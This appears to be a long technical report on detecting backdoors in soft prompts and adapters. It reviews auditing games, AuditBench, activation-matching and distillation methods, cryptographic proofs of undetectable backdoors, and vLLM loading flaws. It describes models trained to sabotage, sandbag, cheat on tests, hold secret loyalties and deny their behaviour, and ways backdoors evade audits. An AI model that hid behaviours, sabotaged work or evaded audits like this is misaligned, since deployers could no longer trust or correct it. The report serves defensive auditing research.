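Attention would be a natural signal for adapting LoRAScan to soft prompts. A soft prompt can influence the rest of the input only through attention, and the model already computes how strongly each position attends to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, so there are 1,024 heads to monitor. A deployer could record these values on ordinary inputs, choose the most stable heads and watch them for sudden spikes. No one seems to have tried this, and a trigger might work without causing a spike.

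The last two signals need only the model's outputs, so a deployer can already use them on a soft prompt. All five need a baseline of clean soft prompts trained for the same base model and a similar task, with different starting points and learning rates.

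## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviours

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how often an audit method works. The TrojAI contests tested detectors this way on whether a model has a backdoor, while in newer trials auditors try to work out what the model does. The published trials seem to use only retrained models, not soft prompts. But the deployer of a soft prompt has an exact clean copy of the model for comparison, which many auditors lack, and several recent methods could use it.

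### Games with human auditors

Human teams have had mixed results. In one 2025 game, according to *AuditBench*, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in an automated scoring system. In another, the auditors had five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, according to Kocher and colleagues.

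An auditing game at Anthropic was more successful. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would achieve this about 3% of the time. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

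The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other faults. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A deployer should likewise read the most suspicious individual outputs and not rely on an average. The task was fairly easy, though, because the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage.

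### AuditBench

Once people have learned a model's hidden behaviour, they can't audit the same model blind again, so it's hard to compare audit tools using human teams. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, instead uses an AI agent that starts each investigation with no memory of the last.

The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

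The researchers planted these behaviours with LoRA adapters, in two stages:

1. They trained a rank-64 adapter to produce the behaviour. For half of the models, the training data was 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. For the other half, it was 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional AI model that behaves this way.
2. They trained a second adapter to stop the model from confessing. An automated questioner drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. Half of the models trained only on the rewritten answers. The others trained with a stronger method, KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

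The researchers then added the two adapters' weights together, so each finished model is a public base model plus a LoRA update. Anyone who uses a shared adapter runs the same combination.

Before the second stage, the models trained on documents revealed their hidden behaviours in answer to about 51% of test questions, and those trained on conversations did so for about 9%. *AuditBench* reports that KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. Asking such a model about itself will therefore rarely reveal its hidden behaviour.

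The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most configurations it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
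| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the reply, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the reply. All three tools helped a great deal when a second model generated 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results, but none helped when the agent had to think of each input itself.

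How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% when the model had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse. Suppliers normally train soft prompts on examples of the wanted behaviour, which resemble the conversations more than the documents, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for soft prompts.

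Even that figure may overstate the agent's ability. An audit counts as a success if one of the agent's ten guesses is correct, even if the other nine are false leads. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. Because the test included no clean models, the results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Narrower behaviours can also be harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models secretly loyal to one politician. Auditors who didn't know whom the models favoured failed to detect the loyalty, and those who did know usually failed too.

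The 58.0% for text completion with generated inputs comes from the latest version of *AuditBench*. It is one percentage point below the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues reported for their introspection adapter, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it first seemed.

### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent by running it on a fixed set of inputs and checking whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

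The first is that the agent often neglected the tool. In two-thirds of the audits where it had text completion without generated inputs, the agent never used text completion. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Petri's standard tests mostly concern sabotage, which few of these models had learned. Steering models towards honesty had a worse side effect, often making them admit to faults they didn't have.

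Finally, the agent sometimes failed to guess the behaviour even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for excessive agreement with the user.

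The firm with the résumé ranker could face the same problem. A comparison of outputs might put "falconry" high on a list of a hundred tokens, but the firm would still have to suspect a trigger and test résumés that mention falconry.

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, is worth trying on soft prompts because it can reveal a trigger. In samples from the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, the users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent tested this lead and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of a version trained on conversations. That version's first adapter was trained only on the assistant's side of the conversations, so the samples revealed which users triggered the behaviour even though the model had not been trained to write their messages.

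Prompt tuning also trains only on the outputs. The firm could therefore give the model the soft prompt and the opening of a résumé, let it write a few thousand résumés, and look for unusual hobbies that keep appearing. This might well fail, since free generation revealed almost nothing about the Harry Potter backdoor.

### Training a clean model to match the suspect

None of the 13 configurations in *AuditBench* let the agent compare the suspect model with the original Llama. Such a comparison is the basis of activation-matched finetuning, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduced in September 2026. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but does need a public model that is probably clean. The method has four steps:

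1. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its internal vectors at the last token of each prompt, in every layer.
2. Train the clean model to produce the same vectors on those prompts.
3. Run a new and more varied set of prompts through both models.
4. Rank the new prompts by how much the two models' vectors differ.

One of the two measures of difference is

difference(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for x).

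Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should agree on most prompts and differ on those that activate the backdoor. They also tend to differ on related prompts, which makes the method practical because the auditor's collection is unlikely to include the exact trigger.

The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above normal, although these prompts didn't activate the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional series was 2.7 standard deviations above normal.

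The ranking was much better than a random order for all eight backdoored models. It also put the most relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It was less useful for DeepSeek-7B, which the researchers checked for political censorship, because neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten.

The test favours the method in two ways. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a real collection of prompts might have none. They also acknowledge that the method is unlikely to find a trigger with no related subjects, such as an arbitrary string of characters. For example, an auditor might find an applicant who wrote "competitive falconry" under "hobbies" through other résumés about birds of prey, but probably wouldn't find one who wrote "xq7 lantern".

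The researchers also tried to evade their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for internal vectors that differed from the clean model's, and concluded that a supplier can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This held in their results, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough. In one version, it still worked on 48% of inputs with the trigger, which might satisfy an applicant who wants to reach the top of the list. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st in that version, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

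### Measuring how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour

Limited-parameter finetuning, which Kane and colleagues published in November 2026, requires examples of the suspected behaviour but not the prompt that triggers it. When only a small share of its parameters can change, a model that already has the hidden behaviour learns it faster than a model that doesn't.

Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues divide by the result of unrestricted training:

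recovered share = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the numbers) / (score after training all of them).

They tested this on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, and only a large automated search had found prompts that cause this. With 5% of the adapter's numbers trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour, compared with 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in this model.

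The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the clean Qwen3-14B they were based on. These are smaller versions of the benchmark's models, trained on conversations and then with KTO, the combination that the agent found hardest to audit. The separation was clearest when 10% to 20% of the numbers were trainable.

The training examples didn't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For a model that argued against AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The firm could write a few hundred example rankings that favour applicants for irrelevant reasons, without knowing which reason the supplier chose. It isn't clear how closely the examples need to match.

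These results are limited evidence of how the method would perform in an ordinary audit. Of 13 models screened, only the seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough were tested. Kane and colleagues didn't measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. An auditor also has to think of a behaviour before testing for it, and each new suspicion requires another set of examples and several more training runs.

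### Using the base model as the clean reference

An auditor who receives a complete model may not know which model it came from, or may have only a later version of the original. In the study of activation matching, some of the clean models were only related to the suspect models, so the two could differ on sensitive questions for reasons unrelated to hidden behaviour. The deployer of a soft prompt or an unmerged LoRA adapter doesn't have this problem, because they can run the same weights with and without it.

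The simplest internal comparison is subtraction. For a text placed after the soft prompt p, let h(ℓ, j) be the internal vector at layer ℓ for the text's j-th token. Then

δ(ℓ, j) = h(ℓ, j) with p − h(ℓ, j) without p.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared retrained models with their originals in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through both and averaged the differences between their internal vectors at a middle layer, using only the first five tokens of each text. They then used Patchscopes to translate the average into words, and also added it to the retrained model's internal vectors to exaggerate its effect. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the average made the model insert recipes into its answers. An AI agent with these results identified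 the general subject of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

Part of the difference would come from adding any soft prompt, whatever its meaning. The prompt shifts the text to later positions and gives every token extra vectors to attend to, so even random vectors would change the internal values. The deployer could measure this effect with random prompts of the same length.

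A bigger difficulty is that the average would probably reveal little beyond the main task. Minder and colleagues found that these traces come from whatever all the training examples have in common, and that adding unrelated examples mostly removed them. Every training example for the résumé ranker involves ranking résumés, but perhaps only one in a hundred contains the trigger. The firm could try training its own clean ranking prompt and subtracting that prompt's average difference, hoping that what remains is specific to the supplier's file.

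Another way to separate the main task from a hidden one is to group tokens whose output scores tend to rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues did this when they compared output scores for a model trained on two subjects, baking and comments in computer code. One group was mainly about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of capital letters, a trace of the headings in the training documents. In a soft prompt, a group of tokens with no connection to résumés would be worth investigating.

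Activation matching should take much less compute for a soft prompt than for a whole model, because a soft prompt has far fewer numbers to adjust. The firm could leave the base model unchanged and train a second soft prompt on ordinary résumés until it produced the same internal vectors as the supplier's. It could then run all its past résumés with each prompt and read those on which the two differed most. If a few earlier applicants happened to mention something close to the trigger, their résumés might stand out.

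The test suggested earlier, which finetunes a limited number of parameters with and without the soft prompt, would also use the base model as a reference. The recovered share would correct for a soft prompt that makes every new behaviour harder to learn. The firm should still run the same test with a clean ranking prompt, since any ranking prompt may make unfair rankings easier to learn.

Introspection adapters also depend on a known base model. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter made even the clean base model report behaviours it didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training. A deployer could run the adapter with and without the soft prompt and ignore any behaviour reported both times.

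An auditor can also train a copy of the clean base model on the suspect's answers and then question the copy. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, did this with 14 of the *AuditBench* models, using the suspects' answers to ordinary chat questions as training data. Under direct questioning, the copies confessed to the hidden behaviour in up to 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the suspects. From just three answers, an auditor could name at least the subject of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the suspects. The copies seem to have learned the behaviour more readily than they learned to hide it.

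Prasanna and colleagues also trained a copy on answers from a model with no hidden behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, it falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of its answers, but for the other two, forming an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, it did so in 16.5%. Models tend to mention these two when pressed to name a goal.

The deployer of a soft prompt could make such a copy by running the base model with the prompt, then training an adapter to give the same answers without it. The copy would have to start from the right model, because confessions increased much less when Prasanna and colleagues used a smaller Llama model. The method may also work poorly on backdoors. Prasanna and colleagues chose models that had learned about their behaviour from documents, because these could describe it before they were trained not to confess. Models trained on conversations seldom could.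 A soft prompt trained only on examples may likewise produce a copy that cannot describe its behaviour.

Nobody seems to have used any of these methods to audit a soft prompt. The closest published work is Maher's comparison of the features that written instructions and soft prompts activate, but the intended behaviour in that work was known and harmless.

### A blind trial with soft prompts

A trial with soft prompts would be cheaper than *AuditBench*, which required training 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, as the large collections that Kongsomjit and colleagues built for their translator suggest. One team could train 200 prompts for a single public base model, with a written description of the stated task for each:

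| Number | What the soft prompt does besides its stated task |
|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing that the team planted |
| 25 | Treats some ordinary inputs unfairly |
| 25 | Responds to a trigger made of natural words |
| 25 | Responds to an arbitrary string or an unusual format |
| 25 | Responds to a trigger, after training to evade the auditors' known methods |

The team should train the clean and backdoored prompts with the same range of settings and check that both kinds have similar accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If the backdoored prompts were longer or less accurate, or had started from different words, an auditor could pick them out without finding any hidden behaviour. The team should also confirm that each backdoor works, since failing to find a broken one isn't a fault in the audit.

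The auditors would receive what a real deployer has: the file, the base model and the description. They wouldn't know how many prompts were clean. For each prompt, they would state the probability that it hides something, describe the suspected behaviour, and decide whether to use the file. The organisers could score the probabilities by their squared error,

(stated probability − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 for a planted prompt and 0 for a clean one. An auditor who always answered 50% would score 0.25. One who gave 97% to every planted prompt and 40% to every clean one would average about 0.08, and lower is better.

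Different auditors, human or automated, should repeat the trial with different tools. Some should have the full base model and others only the combined model's answers, to measure how much the clean reference helps. Because of the tool-to-agent gap, the trial should score the whole investigation and not just the tools' output. Tool developers should practise on separate prompts. *AuditBench* set aside 12 models for this purpose.

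If the auditors raised no false alarms on 100 clean prompts, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Estimates for each kind of planted behaviour would be less precise. If the auditors found 20 of 25 backdoors with natural triggers, the actual detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. That is precise enough to tell a useful method from a useless one, but not to rank two good ones.

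## What proofs say about undetectable backdoors

A blind trial can't show whether a cleverer supplier could plant a backdoor that no audit would find. Cryptographers have proved that a supplier can backdoor some kinds of model so that no efficient checker can tell the result from a clean version. Other proofs show that a deployer can sometimes catch a trigger when someone uses it, or remove a backdoor without finding it. None of these proofs directly covers a soft prompt for a real language model, but they suggest which defences are worth trying.

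### The detection game

The proofs treat detection as a game. An organiser flips a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or plants a backdoor in it. A checker receives the model and has to say which it is. The checker's advantage is

advantage = share of backdoored models it calls backdoored − share of clean models it calls backdoored.

A checker that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02, the difference between the two rates. If half the models are backdoored, it is right 51% of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient checker has an advantage close to zero. A checker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

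The result depends on what the checker can see. A black-box checker can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. A white-box checker, such as the deployer of a soft prompt, also sees every weight.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out a tiny change to any application that will make the model approve it, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

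The black-box theorem covers every procedure for training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also requires. The white-box theorems are stronger, holding even if the checker also has the training data, but they cover only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. One theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of points, all linked to one another, in a random graph. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a fast algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding theorem's guarantee.

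*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors can be white-box undetectable in deep feedforward networks that meet certain conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) tests white-box undetectability on two modern kinds of image classifier, for which it remains a conjecture.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

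A deployer doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor before using it. They can instead check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task with a different game, for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from a given class of functions.
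2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from the same source of inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on more random inputs. The class is defendable if the defender has a method that wins with high probability against every attacker.

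The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the two functions and call the odd one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which. In the résumé example, this rule best fits a supplier who wants to favour a particular applicant whose résumé already exists, and fits less well if the supplier invents an odd phrase.

Without a limit on computing time, the answer depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class has a function matching each possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, the rules "shortlist anyone with at least t years of experience" have VC dimension 1. A single applicant can be shortlisted or rejected depending on t, but no t shortlists the less experienced of two applicants and rejects the other.

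Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

confidence = 1 − c × VC dimension × ε, or 1/2 if that is larger,

where c stays within fixed limits. Their proof implies that the defender fails with a probability of at most about 15 × VC dimension × ε. If the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, the defender fails at most 1.5% of the time. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

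To check an input, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a replacement function from the results, and uses it to predict the answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer. With ε = 1/10,000, each sample would have about 2,000 inputs, few enough that at least 80% of samples contain no altered answer. Most of the predictions therefore reflect the original function.

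### Which functions a fast defender can protect

The general method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do when ε is small enough.

| Class of functions | Efficient defence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes | None beyond a small ε |
| Decision trees of moderate size | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once | All inputs are equally likely |
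| Logic circuits of moderate size | No | One-way functions and strong program obfuscation exist |
| The same circuits, limited to a small depth | Unknown | |

"Moderate" means the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Obfuscation scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The negative result means that if a class contains scrambled programs, an attacker can hide the trigger from every efficient defender, even one who has the full program and the triggering input.

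The defence for decision trees uses an input's depth in the tree rather than learning. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The leaf's depth is the number of tests on the way. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 1/2^k, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 1,000 reaches a depth of 20 or more. Suppose a backdoor changes at most one answer in 2^40, or about a trillion. Then the trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40, because two shallower leaves would share too many inputs, and the backdoor would change the answer on all of them. The trigger rarely reaches a depth of 20 in the original tree, so it almost always does in the backdoored one, and the defender only has to flag inputs that go that deep.

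Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. Monitors that look for unusual activity inside a LoRA adapter use a similar idea. But a counterexample from Christiano and colleagues shows how such a monitor can fail. It uses two logical formulas that differ on only one input, the trigger. In the backdoored formula, every basic operation regularly receives every combination of values on ordinary inputs, so a monitor that checked each operation separately would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

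### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove an undetectable backdoor, much as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

An older method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give the guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

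R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. This defeats a trigger that changes the input by less than R. However, a supplier can use a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers throughout the area around a chosen input, and then the noisy copies are wrong too.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness by running the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose the correct score for an applicant is almost a linear function of some numerical features, and the supplier's model gives 99 to an applicant with the trigger. The defender picks two other points on a straight line through that applicant's features, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is a typical random input. If the model gives 62 at distance 2 and 68 at distance 4, extrapolating back to the applicant gives a score of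 56. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The backdoor can affect the result only if it also corrupts many ordinary inputs, which would noticeably lower the model's accuracy.

The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of times the defender has to run the model doesn't depend on the number of features. The main drawback is precision. With ten features, the model's scores must usually be within 0.005 points for the basic method to guarantee a result within one point. The method extends to polynomials, but the error grows much faster with the polynomial's degree.

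For some functions of yes/no features, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how a defender can produce a complete clean model. Such a function is a weighted sum of simple patterns, none of which has a very small weight. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. A supplier who added or hid a pattern would make the model too inaccurate to pass the initial test. The clean model is therefore essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier provides.

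These methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test with a modest number of labelled examples. They also require the correct answers to have a known structure, such as being nearly linear, which the defender has to assume. If the answers followed no pattern, the defender could learn nothing about a suspicious input from the model's behaviour on other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that cleaning a model would then take about as many examples as training a new one.

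The two 2024 approaches protect against different attackers:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input to protect | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender sees | The function's full description | Only its answers |
| Trusted labelled examples | None | Needed by some methods |
| Goal | Recognise the trigger | Give a safe answer to any input |

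The second approach is closer to the résumé ranker with the "hobbies" trigger, because applicants write their own résumés and can include the phrase deliberately.

### Whether the proofs reach soft prompts

The undetectability theorems concern someone who supplies a whole model. In the black-box theorem, that supplier adds a component to the network, and in the white-box theorems, they choose its random weights. Someone who supplies only a soft prompt can do neither, so the theorems don't show that a soft prompt can contain an undetectable backdoor. They are still a reason to worry about whoever trained the base model.

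A soft prompt's small size gives the deployer one proven advantage. The 20-vector prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 81,920 numbers of 16 bits each, so there are at most 2^1,310,720 such prompts. The VC dimension of a class can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in it, so for a yes/no task such as shortlisting, the VC dimension of these prompts is at most about 1.3 million. The limit for the rank-16 LoRA adapter described earlier is 83 times higher. The theorem of Christiano and colleagues then implies that a defender with unlimited time could recognise a random trigger with at least 98.5% confidence if the backdoor changed no more than one answer in 1.3 billion.

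No firm could use that guarantee directly, because each prediction would require about 260 million examples and a calculation too long to finish. Nobody has measured the true VC dimension, but it is probably much lower, since models seem able to use only a small part of the information a vector can hold.

A practical version of the same defence is plausible. The firm could run the supplier's prompt on 25,000 past résumés, divide the results into five sets, and train its own soft prompt on each set. It would then flag any new résumé on which most of the five copies disagreed with the original. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary résumé in a million, there is only a 2.5% chance that any of the 25,000 contains it. The copies would also make mistakes unrelated to the trigger. If each were wrong on 5% of résumés and the mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.1%, or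 roughly 60 of the firm's 50,000 résumés a year. But the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so there could be many more false alarms. Training takes little enough compute for the firm to try this, but no theorem guarantees that prompt tuning learns well enough, or that the copies behave normally on a phrase absent from their training data.

The firm could also continue training the supplier's prompt on its own trusted examples. For whole networks, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a supplier can add a layer so that ordinary further training leaves the network completely unchanged. A soft prompt can't add a layer to the base model, so this result doesn't apply. But further training may still leave a backdoor in place, because examples without the trigger provide little training signal to change how the prompted model responds to it.

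It is unknown whether a soft prompt could contain a backdoor that no efficient checker can find. The prompt's small size doesn't rule this out. If a base model could run any program written into its prompt, soft prompts could express anything logic circuits can, and the negative result for circuits would apply. Some specially built networks can be made to do a great deal through the prompt alone, but nobody seems to have shown that an ordinary language model can run a scrambled program this way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that covers some language models, but even the versions without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs, and the method is far from practical.

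It is also unknown whether removal without detection can work on ordinary text. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language has the structure this kind of removal requires. The firm could have a trusted model reword every résumé before ranking, which might destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording. But a reworded résumé is still close to the original, so rewording has the same weakness as smoothing. A trigger based on meaning, such as an interest in falconry, would survive.

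The firm can get a much stronger guarantee by restricting the input. Suppose it converts each résumé into a form with ten fields and five options per field, and the model scores one form at a time. There are about 9.8 million possible forms, so the firm could score them all in 27 hours at 100 tests per second. It could then check automatically that improving one field never lowers the score. An odd phrase under "hobbies" would never reach the model, and the check would catch any unusual combination of options that broke this rule. Undetectability proofs don't apply here, because they only hold when there are more possible inputs than anyone can search. However, the ranker loses whatever the form leaves out, and a firm with such a simple form may not need a soft prompt.

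### Why ordinary checks are still useful

The undetectability theorems show that no efficient checker can detect certain backdoors, but they don't show that most backdoors are undetectable. The backdoors in Lelle's adapters came from ordinary training on poisoned data, and a simple test with the right phrases found them. A supplier who wants a provably undetectable backdoor has to use a construction that a theorem covers, and no such construction exists for soft prompts.

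A check that misses some backdoors still lowers the chance that a file that passes is malicious. Suppose 1% of files are malicious, and a check catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. A file that passes then has about a 0.4% chance of being malicious. This benefit shrinks if suppliers learn to evade the check, so the deployer should not assume it will keep catching 60%.

Nobody has tried to hide accidental faults, such as an unfair preference learned from past hiring decisions, so the theorems give no reason to expect a test with matched pairs of résumés to miss them.

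The theorems support ordinary testing in one respect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor must almost never affect inputs from the normal source, because otherwise a checker could find it by sampling. So a supplier who wants the backdoor to stay undetectable can't use it to make the ranker treat 2% of applicants unfairly. If the firm's tests resemble its real applicants, its estimate of how the ranker treats them remains valid even if the file contains an undetectable backdoor.

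## Checking the file and its origin

Every audit described so far starts by loading the supplier's file, and a malformed file can crash or even take over the computer that loads it. A deployer can largely prevent this with a safe file format and a few simple checks. Establishing where a file came from is harder. A digital signature shows who issued the file, and newer methods can show how the supplier trained the prompt, but neither shows that the prompt behaves well. A deployer who can't get enough evidence can often replace the soft prompt.

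### How vLLM loaded soft prompts

vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models on a server. It accepts prompt embeddings, which are input vectors sent in place of text, so a deployer can use this feature to run a soft prompt. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, published in the US government's National Vulnerability Database on 20 November 2025, describes a serious flaw in it. vLLM loaded the vectors without properly checking that they were well formed. Malicious input could make the server write outside the memory reserved for it, which could crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164*, the software company's own assessment, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), from an open database of software flaws, gives the same score.

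The repair took nine months. The official record lists the flaw as patched in version 0.11.1, but that version only turned the feature off by default. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) warned in January that an attacker could still crash any server whose owner turned the feature back on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), a separate June entry for the incomplete repair, adds that memory corruption had also remained possible.

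The new check also had a flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), published in August, a timing error could let an invalid input through when the server processed several at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) therefore calls the 2025 repair incomplete. Version 0.26.0 fixed the error. The flaw's rating of 6.3 uses a newer scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8.8, but it assumes only a limited disruption of service. Until version 0.24.0, a separate flaw let prompt embeddings crash the server with certain models, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026).

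vLLM's developers still treat the feature as risky. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the feature's documentation, includes the warning "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" The firm with the résumé ranker might think that this warning doesn't apply, because only its own staff use the server. But if they send the supplier's file to the server, the supplier has in effect chosen the input.

vLLM's *Security*, the program's security guide, describes another danger. A file of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes when the server loads it, so vLLM limits the expanded size to 2 GiB by default. The 20-vector prompt described earlier needs only about 164 kilobytes, so a server that handles nothing larger could use a far lower limit. The guide also warns that loading LoRA adapters into a running server "is not a secure operation", and that only trusted administrators should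 be able to do it.

### File formats that can't contain code

PyTorch, which most researchers use to train models, normally saves weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* therefore suggests loading models from people and organisations the user trusts. Hugging Face also shows which outside code each pickle file on its site would import, which helps a knowledgeable reader but doesn't make the file safe.

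Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, has no place for instructions. Its documentation on Docs.rs describes three parts:

1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header.
2. The header, a short text that gives each block of numbers a name, a number type, a shape and a position in the file.
3. The numbers themselves.

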